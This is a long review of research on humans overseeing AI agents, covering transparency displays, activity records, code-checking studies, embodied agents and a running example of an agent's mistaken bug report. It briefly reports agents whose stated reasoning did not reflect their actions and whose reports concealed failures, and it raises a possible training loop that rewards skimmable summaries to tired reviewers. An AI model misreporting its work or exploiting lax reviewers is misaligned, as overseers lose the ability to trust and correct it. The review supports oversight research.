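An agent's display can shorten interventions by helping the overseer recover the context. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, sets out three levels of information that an agent can give, one for each part of situation awareness (noticing, understanding and anticipating).

| Level | What the agent shows | What it could have shown on Tuesday |
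|---|---|---|
| 1 | What it is doing and plans to do | Filing a bug report about invoice dates and assigning it to Farah |
| 2 | Why | Farah changed the date handling last week; the agent has not run an export |
| 3 | What it expects to happen | Running the export will reproduce the wrong dates |

The team received only level 1. Level 2 would have revealed the guess to anyone who read it, and level 3 would have added a prediction that people could test. When Farah ran the export and got correct dates, she would have seen that the agent's prediction was wrong, and she might have doubted the diagnosis instead of spending the morning on the clinic's data.

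Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) report in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that, across their studies, people performed better as agents became more transparent. People also considered the transparent agents more trustworthy, which is good only if that judgment was correct.

More information also takes longer to read. *Army scientists improve human-agent teaming by making AI agents more transparent* (2018) describes how hard it is to design displays that don't overwhelm people. In the running example, a short summary that cut context recovery from 2 minutes to 30 seconds would raise the fan-out from 3.4 to 4.4, while a full account of the agent's reasoning that took 4 minutes to read would lower it to 2.7.

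A language model's stated reason may also be wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which agents' written reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions, and in which their reports concealed failures. A level 2 display is therefore most useful when it includes facts that someone can check against the activity record, such as whether the agent ran an export.

### Do agents wear down their overseers?

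The fan-out formula treats the overseer's ability as constant. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an August 2026 position paper, disputes this, arguing that current agents erode the abilities that oversight requires ("oversight degrades the overseer"). Samir Passi, one of its three authors, also co-wrote *The Oversight Fallacy*.

An agent's user is usually also its overseer. The agent produces material faster than anyone can read it, so the user gets tired and starts approving its requests without checking them. Some people automate approval altogether, and the usage records discussed later show how often.

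Supervisors also lose skill over time, because the agent now does the work that kept them in practice. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare cases that still need a person. Those cases also tend to be hard, so a better agent may not increase fan-out. If an improved agent runs for 60 minutes instead of 12, but each remaining intervention takes 15 minutes instead of 3, the fan-out is still 5.

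Developers often train agents using people's approval as a sign of good work. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, this training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review even less likely.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Users' own reports and older research on automation support the claim about fatigue. The paper's evidence for lost skill comes partly from studies of activities other than supervising agents, such as one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The paper calls the training loop "potential" and presents no case in which an agent learned to exploit tired reviewers.

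The slogan also attributes to oversight a loss of skill that delegation may cause. Farah would lose practice at diagnosing faults if an agent did all the diagnosing, whether or not she checked its reports. Checking them might preserve some of her skill. To separate the effects of oversight and delegation, researchers would have to follow people who delegate and check, people who delegate without checking, and people who do the work themselves, and then test them all on the same faults.

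The paper answers three objections:

- **People will adapt**, as they did to search engines. The reply is that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that they have to authorise while a long plan unfolds. This shows that the task is harder. It doesn't show that people can't learn it, and complaints from the first years of a technology can't settle the question.
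- **Better tools and transparency will solve the problem.** The authors partly agree, but reply that explanations still need an attentive reader, can be wrong, and can fix a reader's opinion too early. Cummings and Mitchell's results support both sides. Capacity varied greatly with the software, so tools matter, but the version that gave advice about future workload distracted people from the drones.
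- **Alignment will make oversight unnecessary**, because agents will reliably do what people want. The authors reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on human preferences is a poor remedy if the people giving the preferences have stopped looking closely. The second point depends on the training loop, so it is only as strong as the evidence for that loop.

The proposed remedies include breaks, rotation, regular practice without AI, having people record their own view before they see the agent's, and separating the person who approves work from the person who benefits from it. Organizations could also plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the overseer catches. Repeating this test over months would directly measure whether overseers get worse. The paper warns that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the results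 to evaluate staff.

Nearly all of these remedies take up the overseer's time. If Ruth adopted them, she would have to plan for fewer agents per person than the formula allows. That would reduce the saving in labour, which is usually why a company wanted the agents.

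## Experiments on status displays and activity records

A better display could save an overseer some of that time by making it quicker to see that an agent needs help or to find a mistake in its work. In three experiments from 2026, researchers gave people new displays and measured how they used them. In a fourth experiment, researchers followed programmers step by step as they checked an agent's code.

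### A coloured window at the edge of the screen

Some agents operate a computer by clicking and typing, as a person would, while their user does something else. For *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) first asked 15 users of AI tools and three experts on such agents how they keep track of the AI's work. Many did other tasks during long runs and kept switching windows to check on the AI. When they came back, they often had to scroll through long logs to work out what had happened.

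The resulting prototype, Sidekick, keeps a small window on top of whatever the user is working on. The window shows a one-sentence summary of what the agent is doing, a small screenshot and a colour.

A second AI model determines the colour. After each of the agent's actions, this model compares a screenshot from before the action with one from after it. It then decides whether the screen now matches what the user asked for, or what the agent was trying to do at that step. If nothing changed, or the wrong thing did, it counts an error. The colour depends on the number of errors in a row:

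- Up to 3: green
- 4 to 6: yellow
- 7 or 8: orange
- 9: red, and Sidekick pauses the agent

Because only consecutive errors count, the window will turn red if an agent is stuck on one cell of a spreadsheet, but will probably stay green if an agent types one wrong number and then carries on correctly.

When the user returns to the agent's window, Sidekick plays a spoken summary of the agent's completed actions and shows the matching screenshots with each click or edit marked. The agent stays paused until the summary ends, and colours on the screen then show which changes are most recent. If the user stays to watch, Sidekick reads the agent's reasoning aloud as the agent works.

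Thirty people, averaging about 23 years old, tested this while acting as teaching assistants. Their main task was two-digit arithmetic, worth one point per answer. Meanwhile, the agent copied students' scores from a reference table into three spreadsheet columns of 16 entries each. Chang and colleagues had instructed it to put two random errors into each column. A correct entry earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 12, so the three full columns were worth 144 points if the participant fixed every error and 54 if they fixed none.

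Each person completed eight sessions of eight minutes. They did both tasks without an agent in the first and last sessions. In the other six, they used each of three displays twice, in varying order: an ordinary chat with the agent, the same chat plus text summaries in a window at the edge of the screen, and Sidekick.

| Average per session | No agent | Chat | Text at the edge | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
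| Total score | 115 | 148 | 139 | 162 |
| Spreadsheet score | – | 79 | 69 | 98 |
| Errors in the spreadsheet | – | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Workload rating (0–100) | 64 | 53 | 56 | 54 |

People left about half as many errors with Sidekick as with either text display, and their arithmetic was not measurably worse. Their total score was clearly higher than with text at the edge of the screen. It was also higher than with plain chat, but that difference was less certain (p = 0.079), partly because some people found Sidekick distracting. One said that "too many things going on" had split their attention.

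Surprisingly, people who used the text window did not score significantly better than people with no agent. The window's colour never changed, and one participant said this "made it seem everything was fine". A display that doesn't change when the work is going badly may falsely reassure people.

The experiment tested Sidekick's features together, so it is hard to tell which of them helped. Twenty-one participants credited the colours, 19 the short summaries and 13 the marks on recent changes. Two wrong entries in a column might not have turned the window yellow unless each one took several actions and the second model flagged them all. People may have found many of the errors through the replay and the marked cells instead of the colours.

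The conditions also favoured checking. Participants switched tasks about 12 times in each eight-minute session, whereas Ruth looks at her agent once in a morning. They had the correct scores in front of them, and the 12-point penalty gave them a strong reason to look. Chang and colleagues chose that penalty after pilot participants with smaller penalties overlooked errors. The pilot result fits the prediction that people rarely check an agent's work when their job does not reward it, although a pilot is weak evidence.

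On Tuesday, Sidekick would most likely have shown the invoicing team a green window throughout, because the agent meant to file a report and the screen then showed a filed report.

### Five practices and a dashboard for parallel agents

Programmers often have several agents at work on different tasks at once. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers who did this regularly, usually with two to four agents. They grouped what the developers did into five practices, whose initials spell PILOT:

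- Planning: breaking the work into tasks before starting any agent, and preparing the files and instructions that each one needs.
- Isolating: keeping agents out of each other's files. One developer found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another.
- Logging: writing down what each agent had tried and decided. Another developer had returned to a window unable to remember, or even find, the instructions they had given there.
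- Observing: arranging windows so that a glance takes in every agent.
- Triaging: deciding which agent needs attention now. Developers reacted when an agent finished, asked a question, hit an error or took unexpectedly long. They were most likely to miss the questions and errors.

The ParallelPilot tool supports all five. Its planning screen reads a list of tasks, flags any that would change the same file or depend on another task's result, and proposes which agent should do what and in which order. The developer can revise this plan. A logger then keeps a full record of each agent's session, along with a medium-length summary and a very short one.

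A dashboard shows every task as a card. The card is blue while the agent works and green when the agent reports that it has finished. When the agent needs an answer, the card blinks yellow and shows the question. One click opens the agent's window, where the developer replies.

Sixteen developers at the company tested ParallelPilot. All but one described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel. Each had 20 minutes for a small dating app and 20 minutes for a shopping app, using ParallelPilot for one and only GitHub's Copilot coding assistant for the other. Each app had six tickets, or written requests for a change. Two tickets affected the same file, and two others had to be done in order.

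| Average | Copilot only | With ParallelPilot | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | Yes |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 | Yes |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |
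| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
| Trust in the output (1–7) | 4.50 | 4.69 | No |

Throughput rose by 63%, and people supervised about one more agent at their peak. (The peak isn't a fan-out, since it doesn't show whether all of those agents could stay busy.) The gain looks smaller among people who finished all six tickets both times. Their average time fell from 15.87 to 12.43 minutes, or about 28% more tickets per minute. However, six of the eight people who used ParallelPilot first said they applied what they had learned from it when they later worked without it, which would have made the measured difference smaller than the real one.

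This part of the test measured only speed. Long and colleagues compared the recordings with the code to confirm that each completed ticket matched a real change. They didn't require participants to review the code, and they didn't measure how well participants could tell good code from bad.

The lower half of the table shows the participants' own ratings. With only 16 people, the test could easily have missed a small improvement in control. But on the same seven-point scale, the rating for noticing rose by 2.56 points and the rating for control by only 0.38. When Long and colleagues asked which setup made the agents' output easier to verify, nine people saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose Copilot alone.

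A possible reason, based on the interviews, is that a dashboard that saves effort also takes away some of the knowledge its user needs to correct an agent. One developer said that the plan on the screen encouraged them to keep going, and that they were less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect anything deeply. Another described "giving up my internal representation" of the work. Without the dashboard, people had to reconstruct what each agent was doing every time they switched windows, which was tedious but kept them familiar with the details they needed to step in. Nobody has tested this explanation yet. Doing so would require measuring what people know about the code with and without the dashboard.

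### Which activity records help people find errors

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of activity records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could consult the standard record, which lists every step with summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The person and the agent together got this wrong in 10 of 12 completed attempts. The most common problem, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of those six people noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct answer. Participants complained that the record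 was long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

The second study compared three shorter forms of the record. Participants saw a finished task and had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct.

- A flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order.
- A text with citations explained the answer, and clicking on a phrase opened the relevant screenshot.
- A specification listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, with a tick for each one met, and the assumptions that the agent had made along the way.

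People recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. They also took longest with the specification, at about 525 seconds per task compared with 390 for each of the others. These differences are only suggestive, because each form had its own set of tasks and some tasks may have been easier.

People's written explanations of their mistakes are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent had taken reasonable steps. They had seen where it looked, and because the search seemed sensible, they believed the answer. This counts somewhat against the prediction, from research on workspace awareness, that people will catch wrong conclusions if they can see what an agent has examined. Seeing what the agent had *assumed* may be more useful. For the aquarium, one such assumption was that the family lived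 outside Washington state.

The third study combined these ideas in a new display, which kept the full record and added a specification. Each item in the specification linked to the passage and screenshot that supported it. The display marked an item with a green tick if the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if something contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the standard record. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

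Overall accuracy barely changed, from 72.9% with the standard record to 77.1% with the new display. The published averages also make it possible to work out how often people made each kind of judgment:

| Judgment | Standard record: times | Average confidence (1–7) | New display: times | Average confidence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected a wrong answer | 13 | 3.54 | 13 | 4.23 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 11 | 3.64 | 11 | 4.82 |
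| Accepted a right answer | 22 | 5.05 | 24 | 4.71 |
| Rejected a right answer | 2 | 1.50 | 0 | – |

People caught 13 out of 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from right answers, two of which people had rejected when they used the standard record. They caught wrong answers faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the standard record, people felt much surer when they accepted a right answer (5.05) than a wrong one (3.64), so low confidence was a useful warning of a mistake. With the new display, they felt about equally sure in both cases. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks caused this. They had prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still received one.

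Twelve people are too few to settle this, since the plausible rise in confidence about missed errors ranges from almost nothing to very large. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays. Few people would do that for every task they delegate.

A specification might still have helped the invoicing team. An honest list of assumptions for Tuesday's bug report would have included "the clinic sees the dates as the software wrote them". If Dmitri, who knew about the spreadsheet setting, had opened the report, he could have recognised the mistake from that line alone.

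### Checks that could not have found the defect

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recorded whether people caught an error, but not how their checking went wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed this step by step. In the study, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks, and in two others it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, with a comment that pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which the automatic check did not catch.

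Participants' work had to pass an automatic check before they could hand it in. The instructions explained that the check covered only basic functionality. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

One task was to add up a member's charges. Refunds should have reduced the balance, but the agent's code ignored them. Neither rerunning the example that came with the task nor testing a cancelled charge, which the code also had to handle, would necessarily expose this bug. A charge of $40 followed by a refund of $40 would expose it, because the balance should be zero and the code would return 40.

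Dissanayake and colleagues had usable results for 71 tasks with silent defects. They ended as follows:

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
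| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond the automatic check. But 34 of the 43 failures fall into the first three rows, where participants never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Many asked the agent to check its own work, or ran tests the agent had written without working out what those tests covered.

Farah made the mistake in the fourth row when she misread the correct dates from her own export.

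Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the silent defect. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, confidence averaged 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed.

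People spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on the others, although finding and repairing a defect takes time. They also spent a larger share of their time without typing on the tasks where they fixed the defect, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Eye movements recorded by smart glasses and heart and breathing measures from a watch did not reliably distinguish success from failure. A manager who measured oversight by counting clicks or test runs could easily reward the wrong people.

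After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how well their solutions had done. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. About 92% made extra checks in both rounds, but after the feedback they aimed their checks better and interpreted the results better. Practice or suspicion could also explain the improvement. One participant concluded from the feedback that there might be "a trap in the questions". Planting known errors in an agent's work could provide similar feedback.

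People also fixed silent defects more often right after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 defects that came immediately after a task in which the automatic check had failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the difference could shrink or vanish in a larger study. If it holds up, an obvious mistake by an agent makes its overseer more alert for about one task.

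The overall success rate of 39% (28 of 71) would not carry over to other work because it depended heavily on the defect, from 8% for the hardest to 75% for the easiest. It also varied with skill, from 17% among the six beginners to 57% among the seven advanced programmers. The tasks had no real consequences, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

### Designs with little or no testing

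There is much less evidence for other designs. *Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes small labels at the edge of the screen, one per task, which fade after three seconds unless the user or the agent needs something. It reports no user study. In *Omo*, Hapuarachchi and Edwards (2026) give each project its own room, either in the game Minecraft or in a programming tool. Returning to the room is meant to remind people what they had planned to do there. Hapuarachchi and Edwards use the system themselves and have planned an experiment, but have not yet run it. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a side chat for waits of about a minute with 16 people. The side chat lists choices the agent made that the user's request had left open. With the side chat, people spent 13% of the wait in other browser tabs, down from 35%, but reported a higher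 mental workload.

### Noticing and judging

It is easier to help people notice that something needs attention than to help them judge whether the work is right. Software can detect that an agent has stopped, finished or asked a question without knowing the correct answer. To recognise a wrong answer, people need something to compare it with, which is often outside the agent's record, as on Tuesday, when it was a setting in a clinic's spreadsheet program.

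People left fewer errors in the spreadsheet when they used Sidekick, which might look like an exception, but they had the reference table on the screen and could judge an entry in a few seconds once they knew which one to look at. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* had no such table. They had to think of a test that would come out differently if the code was wrong, and most did not think of one. Displays that direct attention will probably help most where the right answer is easy to look up.

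Even the modest success people had at judging agents' work in these studies may overstate how well overseers would do in practice. The agent in the Sidekick study got one entry in eight wrong. Half of the answers in the final activity-record study were wrong, as was two thirds of the code in *Looks Fine to Me*. People who expect errors that often have more reason to search for them than someone overseeing a more reliable agent.

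Hapuarachchi and Edwards advise builders to treat a status label "as a prompt, not a verdict", after a label in their own system still read "working" when the agent had finished. The advice applies equally to accurate labels. Ruth's count of completed tasks was accurate, but it would have been the same whether the bug report was right or wrong, whereas the result of a test export would have differed. An agent can easily run that test and post the result, but somebody still has to realise that it is the right test to ask for and, as Farah's morning showed, understand the result.

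## Experiments on agents that people can see

People can follow an agent's work from outside, through a dashboard or a log. A builder can also give the agent a visible presence in the workspace, which is a cursor, avatar or body that shows where the agent is and what it attends to. Examples include a cursor that moves through a document, a small character on a drawing canvas, a virtual person and a robot.

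An agent's visible presence may show people where it is working, which is part of workspace awareness. It may also make the agent feel like a social being and make people trust it, whether or not its work deserves trust. A moving cursor could have all three effects at once, so a person who says that the cursor "helped" might mean that it revealed a mistake or only that it felt like company.

### Sharing a canvas with an agent

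In *I See You* (2022), a study that predates today's agents, Schelble, Flathmann and colleagues had teams of three play NeoCITIES, an emergency-response simulation, with either a lot of spatial information or little. Some teams were all human, and others included one or two agents. According to the abstract, members of the mixed teams tended to have a more similar understanding of the task when they had more spatial information, while all-human teams showed the opposite trend. The follow-up comparisons were inconclusive, so either trend could be chance. In written answers, people said the spatial information made the agent easier to understand.

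*When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied professional designers who shared a canvas with an agent in Figma, a program for designing web pages and apps. The study's first system showed the agent as a small character floating over the canvas. A designer could click on an object and say "make this larger". The agent then chose from 38 operations, such as creating a rectangle, and carried out its choice. It compared the canvas before and after to decide whether it had finished. If it hadn't, it started another cycle, up to ten in total. The designer saw every step as it happened, along with short progress messages.

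Ten designers used this system for 15 minutes on one section of a web page and for 25 minutes on a whole page. In interviews, all ten said that they could anticipate the agent's next steps. Five noticed the agent misinterpreting the task while it was still working, and four realised that their own instructions were unclear. One said that seeing the agent create a button was enough: "I don't need to read a paragraph." Another saw the direction the agent was taking with the top of the page and began collecting reference images for the next section.

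The designers could follow what the agent was doing, but the agent didn't distinguish their changes to the canvas from its own. As a result, it sometimes misinterpreted or undid what a designer had just done. Designers who ran into this stopped intervening because, although they could see what was wrong and knew how to fix it, they had no reason to expect the fix to last.

Son and colleagues therefore built a second system, CLEO, which kept the designer's actions apart from its own. If a designer's edit conflicted with CLEO's plan or suggested a new direction, CLEO revised the plan before its next cycle. Designers could also call its name to give it further instructions, or press a button to stop it. Twelve designers with at least two years' experience spent 30 minutes on a missing section of a portfolio site and 40 minutes on a page for a start-up. In a later session, they watched recordings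 of their work and explained what they had been doing.

The designers made 255 requests. They often did several things while CLEO worked on one request, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| What the designer did while CLEO worked | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Watched without stepping in | 70.2% |
| Left it alone and did something else | 69.4% |
| Worked on the design at the same time, for example by editing or copying what CLEO was making | 33.7% |
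| Told it to change its approach or gave it a new task | 26.7% |
| Stopped it | 7.1% |

In about 30% of requests, the designer turned to other work immediately and never watched at all.

When designers didn't know whether the agent could do a task, many watched it from start to finish and didn't step in even when they saw a reason to, because they wanted to see how well it would do. Once they knew what to expect, they left it alone while their own work needed their full attention, and watched it again as that work became less pressing.

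When something did need a response, designers edited the canvas if they were free and found it easier to show a change than to describe it, as with the spacing between elements. They spoke to the agent if they had their own work to do and thought an instruction would be enough. They stopped the agent if they didn't know how to correct it or thought it couldn't do the task. Four designers said they left a problem alone because they were busy and correcting the agent felt like a burden.

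Designers often stepped in for reasons other than mistakes. Poor work was a trigger in 15% of requests, and a misunderstanding of the task was a trigger in 11%. Designers also stepped in when they thought of a new task for the agent (15%), wanted to see or use its results early (15%), wanted to refine details themselves (10%), or got a new idea from the unfinished work (4%). Counting every intervention as a correction would therefore overestimate how many errors people were catching.

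The study can't show how much the visible presence contributed, because every designer used a version with the floating character, the step-by-step changes and the voice control. Designers may have learned more from the changes on the canvas than from the character. The task was also easy to oversee by watching, since a designer can see when a button is misplaced. An unsupported guess in a bug report is harder to notice because it looks like any other sentence.

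Several designers wanted to direct the agent by dragging its character towards an element to say "pay attention to this", or away from their own work to say "carry on over there". Son and colleagues propose this for future systems but have not tested it.

### What a cursor adds

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared AI assistants with and without a cursor. Eighteen computer science students each wrote three small programs, using a different version of an AI assistant for each one. One version acted only when asked. The other two also offered help and changed code unprompted, for example after the student had run the program. One of these two had no visible presence in the editor, while the other had its own cursor and a bubble with messages such as "Writing code...".

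| Average rating (1–7) | Acts only when asked | Acts unprompted, no cursor | Acts unprompted, with cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of what the AI was doing | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |
| Disruption | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| Felt like a tool, not a partner | 5.67 | 4.17 | 3.61 |

Of the two unprompted versions, the one with a cursor got better ratings for awareness and disruption. According to the paper's abstract, it improved both, but neither difference was statistically significant. Students didn't finish their programs measurably faster with it either. The cursor version also organised conversations into threads attached to particular lines of code, which could explain part of any improvement. Eight students said the visible presence helped them follow the AI, while four found it distracting.

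The reliable differences came from whether the AI acted unprompted. Students felt significantly less aware of the AI's actions when it acted unprompted without a cursor than when it acted only on request. Both unprompted versions also felt significantly more like a partner than the on-request version. An agent that acts unprompted may therefore feel social even without a cursor or face.

An agent's cursor can also mislead people. In *It Felt a Bit Eerie*, Yin, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write a short opinion piece about smartphones with an AI editor. For 16 of them, the editor made suggestions only on request. For another 16, suggestions appeared instantly as they wrote. For the rest, the editor moved its own cursor to the right place and typed each suggestion letter by letter. Everyone then tried the other two versions on shorter pieces.

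In interviews, people said the cursor showed them where the AI was working, so they could write somewhere else. Some stopped mid-sentence to see what it would do next, and some felt that the AI was watching them. Others soon ignored it.

The cursor gave people a partly false picture of what the AI was doing. Between suggestions it moved slowly forward, jittered and jumped around, as if the AI were reading. Yin and colleagues had written rules for these movements after observing how eight human coworkers edited a text. The language model received the whole text at once, so the cursor did not show where it was reading. One participant still said that the cursor made it easier to know "where the AI is reviewing stuff". Another correctly suspected that the version without a cursor was also reading the whole text.

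This does little harm in a writing aid, but an overseer who sees a cursor pause on a paragraph may conclude that the agent has checked it. Like an animated face, the pause is informative only if the builder has tied it to the agent's actual steps, and an overseer can't tell from the screen whether the builder has done so.

### A cursor compared with an avatar

People might find a human figure easier to follow than a small cursor. *Exploring Avatar-Based Representations of Desktop Analytical Workflows for Asymmetric Collaborative Visual Analytics* (2026) tested this with 18 people. Each wore a virtual reality headset that surrounded them with documents about a crime and a network diagram of the people and events involved. A recorded experimenter played a distant partner at an ordinary computer, who selected items in the diagram one after another and explained the case aloud.

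Participants watched recordings of the partner in three forms: a cursor, an avatar that stood to one side and pointed with a ray, and an avatar that walked to each item and reached out to it. After each recording, they repeated the selections from memory and answered questions about the case. The easier recordings had 9 to 11 selections. The harder ones had 19 or 20, and in these the partner sometimes returned to an earlier item or jumped to an unconnected one.

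People noticed the avatars more than the cursor, which 11 of the 18 described as small and hard to find. In the easier round, they rated their awareness of the partner higher with either avatar than with the cursor. In the harder round, they rated it higher only with the walking avatar, though they felt less alone with both avatars.

But the avatars barely improved what people remembered. Recall of the selections, the key events and the reasoning did not differ significantly. People summarised the main point better with the walking avatar than with the cursor, but only in the easier round, and with so many comparisons among 18 people this could be chance.

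Fourteen people also said that the walking avatar's body could hide parts of the diagram. In the harder round, they ranked the pointing avatar above the walking one on all five criteria, including how well they could follow the partner and understand the partner's intentions.

Only some of these findings apply to agents, because the partner was human. Whether a person or an agent controls the figure, a large one that points from the side is easy to find, and one that stands in front of the work hides it. The feeling of company is less certain to carry over, because it may depend on knowing that a person is behind the avatar. Participants also heard that person explain each step, which most agents don't do aloud.

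The participants' task also differed from oversight because they had to remember what the partner selected and could not interrupt or correct the partner. Someone can repeat a colleague's steps perfectly without noticing that one was a mistake. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people follow an agent than about how they judge its work.

### Robots in a building and on a screen

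In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026) asked whether people behave differently when the robots and the setting are real. Twenty-eight people had to protect computer servers in two campus buildings. Half walked around the real buildings, and half did the same job in an on-screen replica.

Two robots patrolled the server rooms, sent video to a monitoring room and alerted the participant when they detected an intruder. The participant had to reach the intruder in time, repair any damage and keep the servers from overheating. Each participant did this three times, for 15 minutes each time.

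The two groups didn't differ significantly in trust scores, situation awareness or performance, but with only 14 people in each group, the study could have missed real differences. In interviews, people gave different reasons for trusting the robots.

In the real buildings, people trusted the robots partly because they were physically present. One participant trusted them most of the time because "they're in the room, physically". Yet people in this group preferred to see intruders for themselves, and they described the robots as "pagers" and "glorified security cameras". On the screen, people trusted the robots because their alerts were reliable. One participant had received an alert for every hacked room they found, and had never received a false alarm. The on-screen group more often called the robots assistants or teammates, so a physical body did not make the robots seem more like colleagues.

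Reliable alerts are a better basis for trust than a robot's presence in a room, because people can count missed intruders and false alarms. A robot that is present may still miss an intruder because it is facing the wrong way. One participant in the real buildings became anxious whenever the robots' cameras turned around. A questionnaire that measures only how much people trust a robot can give the same score whether they trust it for its alerts or its presence.

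However, the robots' bodies may not explain the difference. People in the real buildings had to walk between rooms, so they mostly stayed in the monitoring room and watched the robots' video, which might well have led them to see the robots as cameras. People at the screen patrolled more, and reported less physical effort but more mental effort. The researchers who analysed the interviews also knew which group each participant was in, which could have influenced the themes they found.

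### Faces and idle agents

Developers sometimes give an agent a face, hoping that people will trust it more. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared a voice alone with a talking virtual human in *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents*. Ten people with psychological training played distressed first-year students and talked to an AI that offered support. Each had two conversations of about six minutes with each form.

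| Average rating (0–10) | Voice only | Virtual human |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 7.50 | 7.05 |
| Quality of the conversation | 7.50 | 7.00 |
| How well it addressed their concerns | 8.15 | 7.20 |

The voice alone did slightly better on all three ratings, but Wen and colleagues report no significance tests, and ten people are too few to draw conclusions from differences this small. The voice was ChatGPT's voice mode and the virtual human was made by Soul Machines, so people may have been reacting to differences other than the face. One participant said that a friendly face made it easier to talk, while another was distressed when the face showed negative expressions. The study therefore doesn't support the idea that a face increases trust, but it is too weak to show that a face reduces it.

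A body can still make an AI feel more like a social being. In *If I Can See You* (2026), an interview study of AI companions, people said a body made the AI feel present in a shared space, and sometimes intrusive. But they were describing close personal relationships, where company is the purpose, and an overseer at work may want much less company from an AI.

Builders can also show an agent doing something when it has no work. *Observable Social Life Spaces* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that played a restaurant chef in a small virtual town, where it walked around and talked to four other characters. Twenty-four people, in three groups of eight, chatted with the chef on two days. For the first group, the chef had no life in the town. For the second, it had one and could mention it, but people couldn't see it. The third group could also watch the town on the screen.

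People who could watch the town rated the equality of their relationship with the chef 6.56 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.75 when the town was hidden and 5.06 when there was no town. These differences, measured with a single question, were not statistically significant (p = 0.120). Six of the eight people who could watch called the chef something like a partner or friend, but so did five of the eight who only heard about its life, so most of the change in these labels came from the chef's stories. One participant who could watch said that seeing the character move makes "your subconscious" assume it is a person.

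He and colleagues suggest a similar display for agents at work, but they haven't tested it. When an agent had no tasks, people would see it wandering around its virtual world, and they could drag a file onto the window to call it back. The display might keep people from misreading an agent's silence, since a wandering character would show that the agent was free. The word "idle" would also show this, without suggesting that the agent has a life of its own.

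### Evidence for the three effects

Showing where an agent works has the best support, though most of the evidence is for letting people watch the work as it happens. Son and colleagues recorded that designers who could see each step on the canvas used what they saw to plan their own work and decide when to step in. There is less evidence that adding a cursor or an avatar helps further. Programmers finished no faster when the assistant had a cursor, and people in virtual reality remembered a partner's selections no better when the partner had an avatar.

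The evidence that visible presence makes an agent feel like a social being comes from ratings and interviews, which mostly agree. The strongest ratings come from the virtual reality experiment, where the partner was actually a person. This evidence fits the first half of the prediction from social presence theory. The second half, that a face or voice won't help people find errors, remains untested because none of these studies planted mistakes in an agent's work and counted how many of them people caught.

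The evidence for an effect on trust is the weakest. It consists only of ratings, which hardly differed between real and virtual robots or between a voice and a face. None of the comparisons tested whether people trusted an agent more when it made fewer mistakes.

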